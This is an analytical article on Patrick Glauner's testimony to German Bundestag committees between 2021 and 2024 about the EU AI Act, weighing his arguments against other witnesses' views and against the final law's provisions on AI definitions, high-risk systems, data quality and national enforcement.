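# Patrick Glauner's testimony on AI regulation to committees of the German Bundestag

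## Glauner, the Bundestag's hearings and his 2021 case against a separate AI law

Patrick Glauner is professor of artificial intelligence at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Bavaria. Between 2021 and 2026, he testified at least four times to committees of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). In May 2021, two weeks after the European Commission proposed the act, he told members that AI should not have a separate law. By March 2026 the act had become law, and he was advising on a German bill to put it into effect with as little bureaucracy as possible.

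In his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), the written statement for the March 2026 hearing, Glauner describes himself as a university teacher whose teaching and research centre on AI. He adds that he advises companies, governments and other organisations on using it, including on political and regulatory questions, and that he still builds AI applications himself. His 2021 declaration mentioned only companies, which he helped with AI strategies, applications and training courses. Neither declaration names a client. His consulting could give him a reason to oppose or favour regulation, since clients who build AI would like fewer duties, while a complicated law creates work for consultants.

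### How a hearing works

The parliamentary groups, roughly the parties' blocs of members, name the expert witnesses (*Sachverständige*) in proportion to their strength on the committee. The Bundestag's petitions committee has confirmed that nobody can reject a witness whom a group has named. The committee holding the hearing sends out its questions in advance and may ask for a written statement, according to the rules in the Bundestag's *Öffentliche Anhörungen von Ausschüssen*.

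The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), the verbatim record of the September 2022 hearing, opens with the deputy chair, Anna Kassautzki, explaining the procedure. Each witness speaks for about five minutes. Each group then has five minutes for both its questions and the answers, and its members may question any witness. If everyone keeps to time, there is a second round.

A witness whom no member questions does not speak again after the opening statement, so silence on a point in the records is not a concession. Witnesses can contradict each other without responding to each other, and their disagreement becomes explicit mainly when a later speaker chooses to mention it. The computer scientist Michael Backes did so in 2022, when he said he agreed with the previous speakers only in part.

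A parliamentary group's questions don't reveal a witness's politics either, because members call on people whose expertise helps their case and sometimes on people they want to test. For a long time, the public could not always find out which group had invited a witness. In November 2022, the three groups then in government introduced a Bundestag motion to require committees to publish which group had proposed each witness, and to require witnesses to disclose any financial interest in the subject. Glauner's first two appearances came before that motion.

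### The AI Act in outline

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the draft's rules varied with a system's characteristics and risk, and included prohibitions and conformity assessment borrowed from EU product safety law. Conformity assessment requires a provider to show that a system meets the legal requirements before selling it.

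The result is a set of tiers, with a short list of banned practices at the top. High-risk systems come next and have the heaviest duties short of a ban, such as technical documentation and the reporting of serious incidents. Some other systems, such as chatbots, have lighter transparency duties, and most software that uses AI has hardly any duties. The final version of the Act added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks.

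When Glauner first testified, he was judging a draft that was fifteen days old and more than three years from adoption. The adopted law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024. The 2024 text scheduled the bans for February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models for August 2025 and most of the rest for August 2026. High-risk AI in products that already had their own safety rules was given until August 2027.

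### Horizontal and vertical regulation

Most of what Glauner said in 2021 depends on the distinction between vertical and horizontal regulation. Vertical regulation covers a sector or a product, such as cars, aircraft or medical devices. Horizontal regulation, such as the AI Act, covers a technology wherever people use it.

A car that brakes by itself when someone steps into the road could be regulated by a vertical or a horizontal rule. Its neural network estimates from camera images whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, and a controller applies the brakes. A vertical rule applies to the car and might require it to stop short of a test dummy from a given speed, whether a neural network or a few hundred lines of ordinary code made the decision. A horizontal rule applies to the network and might require the manufacturer to show what data it trained the network on, how it documented the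 network and how a person can override it. Much the same requirements would apply to a program that sorts job applications.

Each approach has gaps. The braking test may never reveal that the training images contained hardly any people in wheelchairs, and the questions about data do not establish that the car stops in time. Vertical regulation protects people only in sectors that have their own rules. Cars have extensive rules, but software that ranks job applicants is covered only by general law on discrimination and data protection.

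Glauner firmly favors vertical, or sector-specific, regulation. At the 2022 hearing he told the Bundestag committee that rules have existed for many years wherever life and limb are in serious danger, as in cars, aircraft or nuclear power plants, and that these rules cover use rather than implementation. He said that AI is a very small part of such systems and that the AI Act would regulate it a second time.

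Cars and aircraft don't fit his argument well, though. The Act's full title, which his 2026 statement reproduces, lists older laws that it amends, including the EU regulations on vehicle approval and civil aviation. For AI that serves as a safety component in a car or an aircraft, the sector's law still governs, and the Act requires the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules under that law. The 2021 proposal already took this approach. Medical devices fit his argument better, because their manufacturers must satisfy both the AI Act and the device rules.

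### The meeting of 6 May 2021

The occasion was a joint session of the European affairs committees of the Bundestag and the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The Bundestag's yearly report on cooperation between the two parliaments, *Bericht über die deutsch-französische parlamentarische Zusammenarbeit im Jahr 2021* (2022), calls it a *Fachgespräch* (expert discussion) with two experts from each country. It was less formal than the later hearings, and the procedure described above may not have applied. The two committees had met in the same format in February to discuss the EU's planned law on digital services.

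The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 189* (2021) records that the session ran from 10:30 to 12:30 and that Sabine Thillaye, who chaired the French committee, presided. It lists four experts. The French side brought Antoine Bordes, who directed Facebook's AI research laboratory in Paris, and Raja Chatila, a professor of AI, robotics and ethics at Sorbonne University who sat on the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI. The experts on the German side were Glauner, who had come to criticise the Commission's proposal, and Irina Orssich, an official in the Commission's directorate for digital policy.

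No written record of what the other three said has come to light. The French minutes give only the names and a link to a video, with no transcript. The Assemblée nationale's *Bilan d'activité de la commission des affaires européennes* (2021), the French committee's report on its year, also gives only the names, and the Bundestag's report is just as brief. The speakers' job titles are not evidence of what they told members, including whether Orssich defended the draft or Chatila, an ethicist, welcomed it.

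On the day Glauner testified, the Deggendorf Institute of Technology's *Deggendorf expertise in demand in the Bundestag* (2021) quoted him as explaining why "AI should not be regulated by its own legislation". Within weeks he had turned his evidence into a short paper, *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021). He presents it as an assessment based on what he told the two committees, but it is not a transcript.

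### Why no separate law

Glauner begins the paper by claiming that existing law is sufficient. Safety rules for healthcare, aviation or nuclear power cover what a system is for, with little regard to whether it relies on hardware, ordinary software or AI. Because AI is usually a small component and most uses of it are harmless, Glauner considers it impractical to regulate that component separately. He also expects a separate law to make responsibility less clear, with companies and authorities arguing over which rules govern a given fault. He notes that nobody has tried to regulate signal processing, the field behind audio compression and radar, as broadly and regardless of its use, although it shares many methods with AI.

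He concludes from this that lawmakers should legislate only for novel uses that existing law does not yet cover, and that the new provisions should not mention AI. He reasons that a practice bad enough to ban is equally bad when done without AI, and a ban worded around AI would miss that case. Before adding any prohibition, he argues, the EU should check whether criminal law or its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already forbids the practice. Otherwise companies could face double or contradictory requirements, for example in automated lending.

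This is the best part of his case. The advice on wording is sound whatever one thinks of the AI Act, and the worry about double regulation is reasonable. But he does not test his empirical claim that existing law already covers AI. The university's press release quotes him as saying that existing rules cover safety-critical uses "in almost all cases". The paper contains no survey of sector law that would show this, and it does not say which novel uses fall outside. If only a handful of unusual uses do, a few amendments would be enough. The argument for one common law is much stronger if they include hiring, school admissions and welfare decisions, where the harm is to people's rights and there are no product inspections. Evidence about physical safety cannot show whether existing law is adequate for those decisions.

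He cites two industry bodies in support: Bitkom, the federation of German digital companies, and the German AI Association, which wanted to apply existing sector rules and adapt them where necessary. According to the press release, Glauner was then deputy head of the German AI Association's Bavarian group. The paper's footnote on his professional background does not mention this role.

### What he expected the law to do

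Glauner wrote that the proposal would make it almost impossible to develop or use AI in safety-critical fields such as healthcare anywhere in the EU. The press release gives a broader version, in which AI in general would become significantly more difficult "or even impossible".

Two of his objections, to the breadth of the proposal's definition of AI and of its high-risk category, came up again at length in September 2022. His other objections concerned the burden the law would impose. He compared the duties to document, register and report on high-risk systems with those for running a nuclear power plant or developing an aircraft. He read the draft's provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision and guidance, as requiring companies to hand over all their data and AI, and he asked who would be liable if that material leaked. He also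 argued that the draft's rules on access to companies' data and documentation would in practice force the Commission to bring all of the EU's AI expertise into public authorities and spend hundreds of billions of euros on infrastructure.

He gives no calculation or source for that last figure. Inspecting a company's training data when there is reason to do so is a far smaller task than the one he describes. He also makes the nuclear comparison without saying what either regime costs. His question about leaks is better, because a company that opens its models to an authority takes on a new risk and would want to know who pays if something goes wrong.

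He also thought the law would hurt European companies and help their foreign competitors. He argued that the GDPR, which was meant in part to limit the power of American cloud providers, had increased it, because those providers could afford lawyers and fines and smaller European firms could not. He expected the AI Act to repeat the mistake and leave European companies open to takeover by Chinese ones. His reasoning is plausible, since a fixed cost of compliance weighs more on a small firm. However, his only evidence for the GDPR's effect is a Bloomberg opinion column whose web address dates it to November 2018, six months after the GDPR began to apply, which is early to judge a law's effect on market power.

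Glauner did not want less regulation on every point. He complained that the Commission had toned down earlier drafts on social networks, where he saw a realistic danger of AI influencing society. He also listed liability, military uses and transitional arrangements as matters the proposal had missed or handled inadequately. The proposal did address the last two, so his objection there could only be to how it handled them. It expressly excluded AI made or used only for military purposes, and it exempted most high-risk systems already on the market until someone changed them significantly.

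### What he proposed instead

Instead of a law, he wanted a "High-Tech Agenda Europe" modelled on a Bavarian state government programme. It would pay for broad training in AI, better-targeted projects between universities and companies, and a top European research institution like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. His examples of the Bavarian model included new degree programmes, AI centres in rural areas and a project on AI-based production planning that his own institute ran with a start-up. He gave no budget for the European version, although he had criticised the Commission's 2020 AI white paper for proposing investments that looked negligible compared with China's.

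None of this requires dropping the AI Act. A government can fund a laboratory and regulate medical software in the same year, and the Commission was already pursuing both funding and regulation. In *Background Discussion*, an event at the European think tank interface, Orssich's questioner described the regulation as only one part of the package of 21 April 2021. Orssich replied that member states had national AI strategies partly because the Commission had asked for them. The proposal to spend more on research addresses Glauner's worry about competitiveness, but not what should happen when an AI system harms someone.

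In May 2022 the Luxembourg parliament invited Glauner to the launch of its new research service, where he made the same case, calling the AI Act unnecessary and warning of massive overregulation, according to the Technische Hochschule Deggendorf's *THD-Expertise auch in Luxemburg gefragt* (2022). Luxembourg's was the third national parliament he had advised within a year. Four months later he testified to the Bundestag again, this time at a formal public hearing with seven other witnesses, several of whom wanted the law he opposed.

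## The September 2022 hearing: what counts as AI and what counts as high risk

On 26 September 2022 the Bundestag's Digital Committee held a public hearing on the draft AI Act. Glauner was a late substitute for Daniel Abbou, managing director of the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), who had fallen ill. Glauner told members that he had advised Abbou on the association's written statement.

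That statement and Glauner's own remarks differ in tone and sometimes in substance. In *Statement by Daniel Abbou on the AI Act*, Abbou (2022) called AI one of the crucial technologies of the future and wanted its use to reflect European and democratic values. In its statement, the association welcomed the draft's risk-based approach and asked for corrections to it. Glauner told the committee that the act as drafted would make AI in Europe impossible.

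At the time of the hearing, member states were still negotiating the wording in the Council, where the Czech presidency had circulated a compromise text in July. According to the German AI Association (2023), the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Glauner directed some of his criticism at the Commission's 2021 wording, which, as he acknowledged, the negotiators were already changing.

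### Whether a calculator is AI

The 2021 draft counted software as AI if its developers had used any technique on a list and it produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list covered machine learning, logic-based systems, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. Glauner said that averaging two numbers is a statistical method, so every pocket calculator would count as AI.

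The example is exaggerated, but several witnesses agreed with its point. Michael Backes, who heads the CISPA research centre for information security, agreed that the definition covered much or most software. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, said it covered Excel spreadsheets. In his written answers to the committee, *EU-Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz unter Einbeziehung von Wettbewerbsfähigkeit im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz*, the technologist Jürgen Geuter (2022) said the draft affected practically all software because every IT system relies on logic to some degree. Members of the Bundestag had already asked the government in August whether the definition would cover conventional software.

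Still, a broad definition does little damage by itself. Under the draft, the maker of a calculator that counted as AI had hardly any duties unless the calculator was built for a high-risk purpose. Joachim Bühler, managing director of the TÜV association, whose members test the safety of cars, lifts and other technology, likewise told the committee that the definition was open to debate but that the real issue was the high-risk category.

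Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, wanted to keep the definition of AI broad. Her example was SyRI, which Dutch authorities used to look for benefit fraud until a court stopped it on human rights grounds. (The Bundestag's record prints the name as "Siri".) Her written statement, *Sachverständigenstellungnahme* (2022), describes SyRI as a spreadsheet and a script that produced risk profiles. She argued that a simple system can do as much harm as a complicated one, and that a narrow definition would reward companies for choosing simpler techniques to escape the law. Oliver Suchy of the German trade union federation DGB also wanted a broad definition, so that the law would still cover software for managing staff.

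Müller, Glauner and Andrulis all thought the technique irrelevant to the harm. Glauner had used this premise in 2021 to argue against bans worded around AI, and Andrulis asked the committee whether it would matter if somebody discriminated with punch cards. Glauner and Andrulis took it as a reason to have little or no law specific to AI, while Müller took it as a reason for an AI law to cover nearly everything. Her conclusion stretches the meaning of "AI" considerably, but it protects more people if no general law on automated decisions is coming.

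The adopted Article 3(1) dropped the list of techniques and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The inference requirement is important because the recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The new wording closely follows the OECD's definition, as the association had requested.

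Doubts about whether simple statistics count as AI continued after the law was adopted. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja HAHN* lists a November 2024 question on this from Hahn, a member of the European Parliament. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that exclude ordinary spreadsheets and software for averaging survey results from the definition of AI. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they are less clear about regression, which fits a simple formula to data. The Commission excludes some uses of regression but acknowledges that such models can infer.

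Glauner's objection to the definition was therefore sound, and the final law largely addressed it. But as Müller predicted, a system like SyRI may now fall outside the AI Act altogether if people wrote all its rules.

### How much AI is high risk

Glauner gave the committee two accounts of what the high-risk category should contain. In his opening statement, he named systems that could do enormous damage to life and limb, and state systems that could seriously affect fundamental rights. When Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU later asked him about the category, he wanted to confine it to absolute danger to life and limb, where he said sector rules already covered almost everything. The second account leaves out welfare fraud detection, which the first would include, and neither includes a private employer's hiring software.

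He also thought the draft's high-risk category was almost limitless. He said a Google search would be high-risk because the result could in theory cause psychological harm, and he guessed that the share of high-risk systems would approach 100%. Bühler had just put the share at 5 to 15%, citing estimates he did not name. The Commission had given the same range in its 2021 impact assessment.

The Google example doesn't match the draft. A system could be high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU law already required an independent test. It could also be high-risk if Annex III listed its purpose. The list covered eight areas, including education, hiring, public benefits and policing, but not web search. The draft did mention psychological harm, but in its ban on manipulative systems. Parliament later proposed adding the recommendation systems of the largest social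 networks to Annex III, but the final law left them out.

Six months later, appliedAI (2023), a German initiative that promotes AI in business, published a better estimate of the high-risk share than either man's. It classified more than 100 systems from company departments such as marketing, production and purchasing, using the 2021 draft and the state of Parliament's discussions in early 2022. It found 19% of the systems to be high-risk and 41% low-risk, and could not settle the class of the other 39%. Even if every unclear case turned out to be high-risk, the total would be 58%, far below Glauner's guess. Bühler's range looks too low, though the sample does not represent all AI in Europe. The large share of unclear cases shows that Glauner was right to complain about vague boundaries, though he was wrong about where they lay.

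The Czech compromise text proposed a narrower high-risk category. As Müller described it, a system on the list would be high-risk only if its output took effect immediately or was the sole basis for a decision. She objected that this would exempt systems that merely advise an official, and cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Catelijne Muller, who heads the Dutch organisation ALLAI, told the committee that an AI system had wrongly classified tens of thousands of people as potential fraudsters. The affair brought down the Dutch government. It shows how an advisory score can ruin people, although harsh rules on repaying benefits also did much of the damage, so a law on AI would not have prevented all of it.

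Geuter liked the narrower Czech definition of AI but agreed with Müller on this point. He warned that exempting every system with a human in the loop would offer an easy way around the law, because employees who overrule software may get into trouble at work or create a lot of extra work for themselves. *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022), published on the day of the hearing by the SPD-Fraktion, the governing Social Democrats' parliamentary group, also backed the German government's objections to softening the high-risk classification.

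The adopted Article 6 is a compromise. A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a human assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Annex III also covers systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so an algorithm like the Dutch one would very probably be high-risk.

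In *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) report that the companies they interviewed generally supported the risk-based approach but still struggled to work out which systems were high-risk. The study drew on 15 interview sessions with companies and civil society groups and a workshop with 15 participants. The German AI Association supported the study, so the choice of participants may favour industry, but the result is consistent with appliedAI's 39%.

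Glauner opposed extending the ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour, to companies. The 2021 draft banned it only for public authorities, and he argued that private scoring could be harmless, as when a call centre answers angry callers first. The final ban covers companies as well. It applies only where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages, so it probably does not cover his call centre example.

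### Cancer detection, self-driving cars and the business of testing

Bühler defended the high-risk category with two examples. He asked who would want cancer detection software to miss their cancer, and recalled the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her correctly. Glauner answered both points when Kemmer questioned him.

On cancer, Glauner said that the doctor makes the final decision and that AI could relieve doctors of routine cases. He added that AI makes mistakes, as people do, but that its mistakes can be traced and corrected. Backes, by contrast, had said in his opening statement that most of these systems are black boxes and that nobody can currently say how they reach their decisions. In the second round, he gave the example of a self-driving car that developers had trained on virtual backgrounds. Without their knowledge, it had learned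 to brake whenever the sun was at the top right. Engineers can retrain such a system once they notice the fault, so Glauner is right that mistakes can be corrected, but noticing them is the difficult part.

The final law does not reflect his argument about doctors. Software that doctors use for diagnosis is high-risk if it needs an independent test under the rules for medical devices, regardless of who makes the final decision. The exception for systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment applies to the uses listed in Annex III, not to products.

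Glauner said that autonomous vehicles kill far fewer people per kilometre than ordinary traffic. He gave no figures, and nobody could have had good ones in 2022, because human drivers cover well over a hundred million kilometres for each death and driverless cars had not driven nearly enough for a comparison. Bühler's example was not much better, because the draft left most of the regulation of cars to vehicle law.

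Glauner then said that the AI Act would be a source of money for some people, adding that he did not mean the TÜV. The TÜV does have an obvious interest. The TÜV-Verband's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022) called for an independent body to test every high-risk system before sale, and the association's members sell such tests. Bühler argued that developers lack the skills and distance to examine their own products, and compared self-assessment to children marking their own dictations.

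Witnesses with no commercial interest in testing also distrusted self-assessment. The DGB's *Stellungnahme zur EU-Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* (2022) rejected it for systems used in work and education, and Geuter thought external tests necessary. Under the adopted law, however, providers assess most systems on the Annex III list themselves, and only some biometric systems need an outside examiner. Companies must repeat the assessment after a substantial change. The Czech text had deleted this duty, and the TÜV-Verband wanted it restored.

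### Perfect data

Glauner's objection to the data requirements had a firmer basis. Article 10(3) of the draft required the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. He called this technically impossible, and the association called it unrealistic. Real data sets have mislabelled images and missing entries, and they leave out people who declined to take part. An inspector who read the provision literally could therefore have failed any real data set.

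He overstated the requirement by saying that data also had to be free of bias, whereas the draft required developers to examine it for possible biases. Angela Müller answered the charge that some requirements were not technically feasible with the general principle that society should set the criteria and not let technology overrun it. That principle is fair, but it does not help a developer who is legally required to do something impossible.

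The adopted text requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. This meets the main objection. Glauner already knew of the softer wording in September 2022 and asked what "best possible" would mean in the end. The question is reasonable, but most safety law uses such standards, and technical norms and court cases clarify what they require over time.

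He also argued that a complete data set would violate the GDPR. He would be right if "complete" meant data on everybody, but the draft's recitals tied completeness to the purpose of the system. A hospital, for example, can test a tumour detector without holding every patient's scan. There is a narrower conflict with the GDPR, because a developer may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects strictly, to check whether software treats ethnic groups differently. Both the draft and the final Article 10(5) allow developers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose, under strict conditions.

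### What small firms can afford

Glauner said that small and medium-sized companies could not study hundreds of pages of rules, pay external examiners or fight lawsuits. The association doubted that start-ups could afford even a self-assessment, because it would require a quality management system.

Andrulis made this argument best because he ran such a company. He said that large American providers can hire whole teams to write documentation, while for a firm the size of his it took an enormous effort. He added that special rules for start-ups would help only a little, because his customers and partners had to comply with the whole law and would pass its demands on to him.

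The other side argued that clear rules help small firms. Catelijne Muller said that common standards create legal clarity and a level playing field, and pointed out that high-risk systems remain legal. Suchy said that companies hesitate to use AI because they are unsure what it does and how it reaches decisions. Bitkom (2022) reported that 65% of companies saw AI as an opportunity for their business but only 9% used it. In its list of questions, the committee cited another Bitkom survey, in which 49% of companies named legal uncertainty as an obstacle. That figure could support either side, since a new law can both reduce legal uncertainty and add to it.

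When the Council approved the AI Act in May 2024, the KI Bundesverband (2024) said that the end of the legislative process gave its members considerable clarity about the coming rules. Eighteen months later, participants in interviews by Hacker and colleagues reported uncertainty, high compliance costs and a disproportionate burden on smaller firms, though some also saw compliance as a competitive advantage. The final Act has concessions for small companies, including simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, but none of them solves the problem with customers that Andrulis described.

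### Twenty-seven AI laws

Joana Cotar of the AfD asked Glauner what other countries did better. He praised Bavaria's spending on AI, then said he often heard the Commission warn that without an EU law there would soon be 27 national ones. He did not think this would be bad, arguing that Europe was built on competition between states and that many countries would be unable to enforce a common law anyway. He cited the GDPR as evidence, pointing to disagreements among Germany's many data protection authorities and to a Luxembourg authority that he said had five employees and did not care about anything.

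Luxembourg is a poor example of weak enforcement. Its data protection authority had already fined Amazon 746 million euros in July 2021, then the largest fine under the GDPR. Uneven enforcement is a problem, but separate national laws would not give a weak authority more staff.

The argument also conflicts with the rest of his testimony. He had just said that small companies could not cope with one long law. A start-up that sold software across the EU might have to study 27 national laws, while a large American competitor could more easily pay for the lawyers. He also said he wanted goods and services to move freely, but differing national requirements for the same product are a well-known obstacle to that.

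The association he was representing wanted the opposite, with harmonised penalties across Europe and identical cases treated the same in every member state. Geuter warned of a "race to the bottom" in which states weaken the rules to attract business. Backes feared the same for regulatory sandboxes, expecting companies to go wherever the tests were laxest. In 2025, some of the people Hacker and colleagues interviewed said they welcomed the Act partly because it set EU-wide rules in place of national ones. Competition between laws can reveal which rules work, but Glauner did not explain how it would avoid rewarding the most permissive country.

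The final law leaves member states little room of this kind. One exception is AI at work. Suchy, speaking for the trade unions, had asked for a clause that would let states and collective agreements set specific rules in this area, and Article 2(11) allows rules that are more favourable to workers.

### Research, open-source code and liability

Glauner told Kemmer that the AI Act's limits on research would not matter in Germany, because the constitution protects even unlawful research. He had looked this up in a legal commentary the weekend before. But EU law generally takes precedence over national law, so a German commentary can't settle the question. The final Act made it largely moot by exempting systems developed solely for scientific research.

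In the second round of questions, Glauner raised a newer problem, the rules the Council had added for "general purpose" AI. He cited an article by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, on what these rules could mean for open-source software, which anyone may use and change. He said that if his students published a program for linear regression and a stranger used it for something evil, the students would be liable, and developers would stop sharing code.

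The worry was reasonable because the Council had worded its definition loosely. The adopted law defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which linear regression cannot do. The law also exempts open-source AI systems unless they are supplied for uses that are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Providers of open-source general-purpose models have fewer duties than other providers, unless their models are among the most powerful.

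Cotar also asked him whether, when someone suffers damage, companies should have to prove that their AI had worked properly. Glauner did not say who should bear the burden of proof. He wanted the EU to rewrite its decades-old product liability law for all digital products, which he thought would make special liability rules for AI unnecessary. Within days the Commission proposed a revised product liability directive and a separate one on AI liability, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a bulletin from the internet industry association eco. The EU adopted the revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software, in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the proposed AI directive in 2025.

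## The May 2024 hearing: who should enforce the AI Act in Germany

Glauner's third known appearance was on 15 May 2024, when the Digital Committee heard eight witnesses and a guest from the European Commission on how much freedom the AI Act leaves to member states. By then, almost nothing about the Act itself was left to decide. The member states' ambassadors approved the final text the same day, as minutes of the Council of the EU show, and ministers adopted it on 21 May.

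Glauner joined by video. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), he still firmly believed that nobody needed the Act and still found its definition of AI and its high-risk category vague. But the Act was now a reality, and he wanted Germany to apply it in a practical, cheap and innovation-friendly way.

Kilian Groß, who headed the European Commission's unit for AI policy, told the hearing that Germany could change little. The Act applies directly, and member states may add rules only where it expressly lets them, for example on biometric identification and AI at work. They may restrict how people use AI but not set extra conditions for selling it. Germany also could not lighten the duties that Glauner objected to. It could choose who would enforce them, and the Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024) confirmed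 that member states are largely free to organise enforcement.

### One authority or many

Each member state has to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test products before sale. Glauner told the committee that no single AI authority could supervise everything, because AI is used in farming, mechanical engineering and other fields, and knowledge of the field is essential. Judging whether a self-steering harvester reliably stops for a person in tall crops, for example, requires knowledge of harvesters. He wanted the authorities for each sector to acquire their own AI expertise.

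He also mentioned the main difficulty with this plan, which is the number of market surveillance authorities in Germany. He had heard at an earlier session of the committee that there are 200 or 300.

The witnesses from business wanted more centralisation than Glauner did. Nicole Büttner-Thiel, deputy chair of the German start-up association, asked for one central point of contact and fast procedures. She feared that a company would face separate authorities for data protection, risk assessment and market surveillance, and would have to wait while those authorities settled their disagreements. Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI Association and head of the AI testing company CertifAI, wanted to place AI supervision in an existing federal body such as the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms and energy networks. He also proposed a task force to help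 state and sector authorities interpret the Act in the same way.

Lajla Fetic, an AI governance expert, also recommended central coordination, so that people with a complaint would not have to work out which state's office was responsible. She declined to choose between the Federal Network Agency and the data protection authorities, calling that a political decision. She considered the Network Agency the more conventional choice for product safety, but said it would need staff who understood fundamental rights. The data protection authorities had that knowledge, she said, but might lack experience of product testing.

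Glauner's point about sector knowledge had wide support in both camps where a competent regulator existed. Kilian and Fetic both wanted BaFin, the federal financial regulator, to keep responsibility for AI in banking. In his written statement, *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2024) pointed out that BaFin's rules already oblige banks to validate the AI components of their credit risk models. Fetic also wanted to leave medical devices with their own regulators.

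His plan is weakest in areas that have no regulator of their own. There is no equivalent of BaFin for software that ranks job applicants or decides on school places. His examples came from farming and machinery, as his examples in 2021 had come from aviation and nuclear power, and he did not say who would supervise other uses of AI. Germany's later draft bill combines the two approaches, with the Federal Network Agency at the centre and BaFin in charge of finance, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

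### Why Germany can't simply share the work

David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, told the committee that the constitution does not allow a federal AI centre to work jointly with the states' sector authorities on supervision, because that would be mixed administration (*Mischverwaltung*). He said Parliament could either give supervision to a federal authority alone or leave it to the states and their existing offices.

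Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, the states carry out federal laws unless it allows the federation to do so. Each level has to perform its own tasks with its own staff, so that citizens can tell who is responsible for a decision. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on this principle to rule that job centres run jointly by the Federal Employment Agency and local authorities were unconstitutional. Parliament had to amend the Basic Law in 2010 to keep them.

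A federal task force could probably train state officials and circulate advice lawfully, but it probably could not tell a state office how to decide a case. Kilian described his task force as ensuring a uniform interpretation, which could mean giving either advice or instructions. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU asked him about a treaty between the federation and the states, an idea from his written statement, but he answered by explaining the advantages of a federal authority.

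Roth-Isigkeit saw hardly any alternative to centralisation. He thought the federation could take on the whole task under Article 87(3) of the Basic Law, which lets it create federal authorities in fields where it may legislate. He mentioned that his colleague Mario Martini disagreed and favoured a state treaty. Martini and Botta (2024) had examined the options that same month in *Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, a study for the Bertelsmann foundation. As Roth-Isigkeit described it, the dispute was over whether a federal AI authority would inevitably end up supervising the AI that state authorities use. He thought it would not, because the Act is product safety law and mainly binds the companies that provide AI systems. But the Act also places duties on those who use high-risk systems, including public authorities, so Martini's concern is serious.

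Roth-Isigkeit wanted to leave the states a role in advising companies, perhaps through regional innovation centres. The conference of the states' digital ministers (DMK) later cited him when it asked for the same.

The constitutional problem also affects Glauner's plan, although nobody raised this at the hearing. State offices do most of Germany's market surveillance of ordinary products. Leaving AI surveillance to them is lawful, but then no federal body can make them all interpret the Act the same way.

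### Data protection as a warning

Glauner opposed having data protection or consumer protection bodies run the supervision because he did not believe Europe would stay competitive if they did. He cited studies, reported in the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, of the share of economic output that countries hoped to generate with AI, which in some cases was 40%. He did not name the countries or the studies, and a government's target does not show which regulator would help to reach it.

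He said that enforcement of the GDPR had not worked and that companies lacked legal certainty even between one German state and the next. As an example, Kilian said that founders found dealings with the data protection authorities considerably more intensive in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich or Baden-Württemberg. Büttner-Thiel said that the number of contacts in data protection was hindering innovation. In June 2024 business associations warned against another patchwork across the EU like the one in data protection, in a paper published by the Bankenverband (2024), the association of private banks.

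These impressions come from people whom the authorities regulate, and none of the witnesses gave figures. But the impressions agree, and one would expect uneven enforcement when each state has its own independent authority.

This evidence supports a central authority, which Glauner had just rejected. Companies get different answers in Hamburg and Munich because there are two authorities, regardless of what their officials think about innovation. Hundreds of sector offices could easily give conflicting answers even more often. Glauner's position had also changed since 2022, when he told the same committee that 27 national AI laws would not be a bad thing.

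The Act rules out part of what Glauner wanted. For certain high-risk uses in policing, border control and the courts, it requires member states to choose either data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions of independence.

Lina Ehrig, of the federation of German consumer organisations, thought the Federal Network Agency was a logical choice to take charge of enforcement, since it already coordinated other authorities under the EU's rules for online platforms. She wanted the agency to stay in contact with people who complained throughout the process, so that authorities could not pass them back and forth. She also wanted it to have an independent advisory board with members from civil society, research and business. Asked about the board, Groß said that the EU already had a forum for civil society and that national boards were up to member states.

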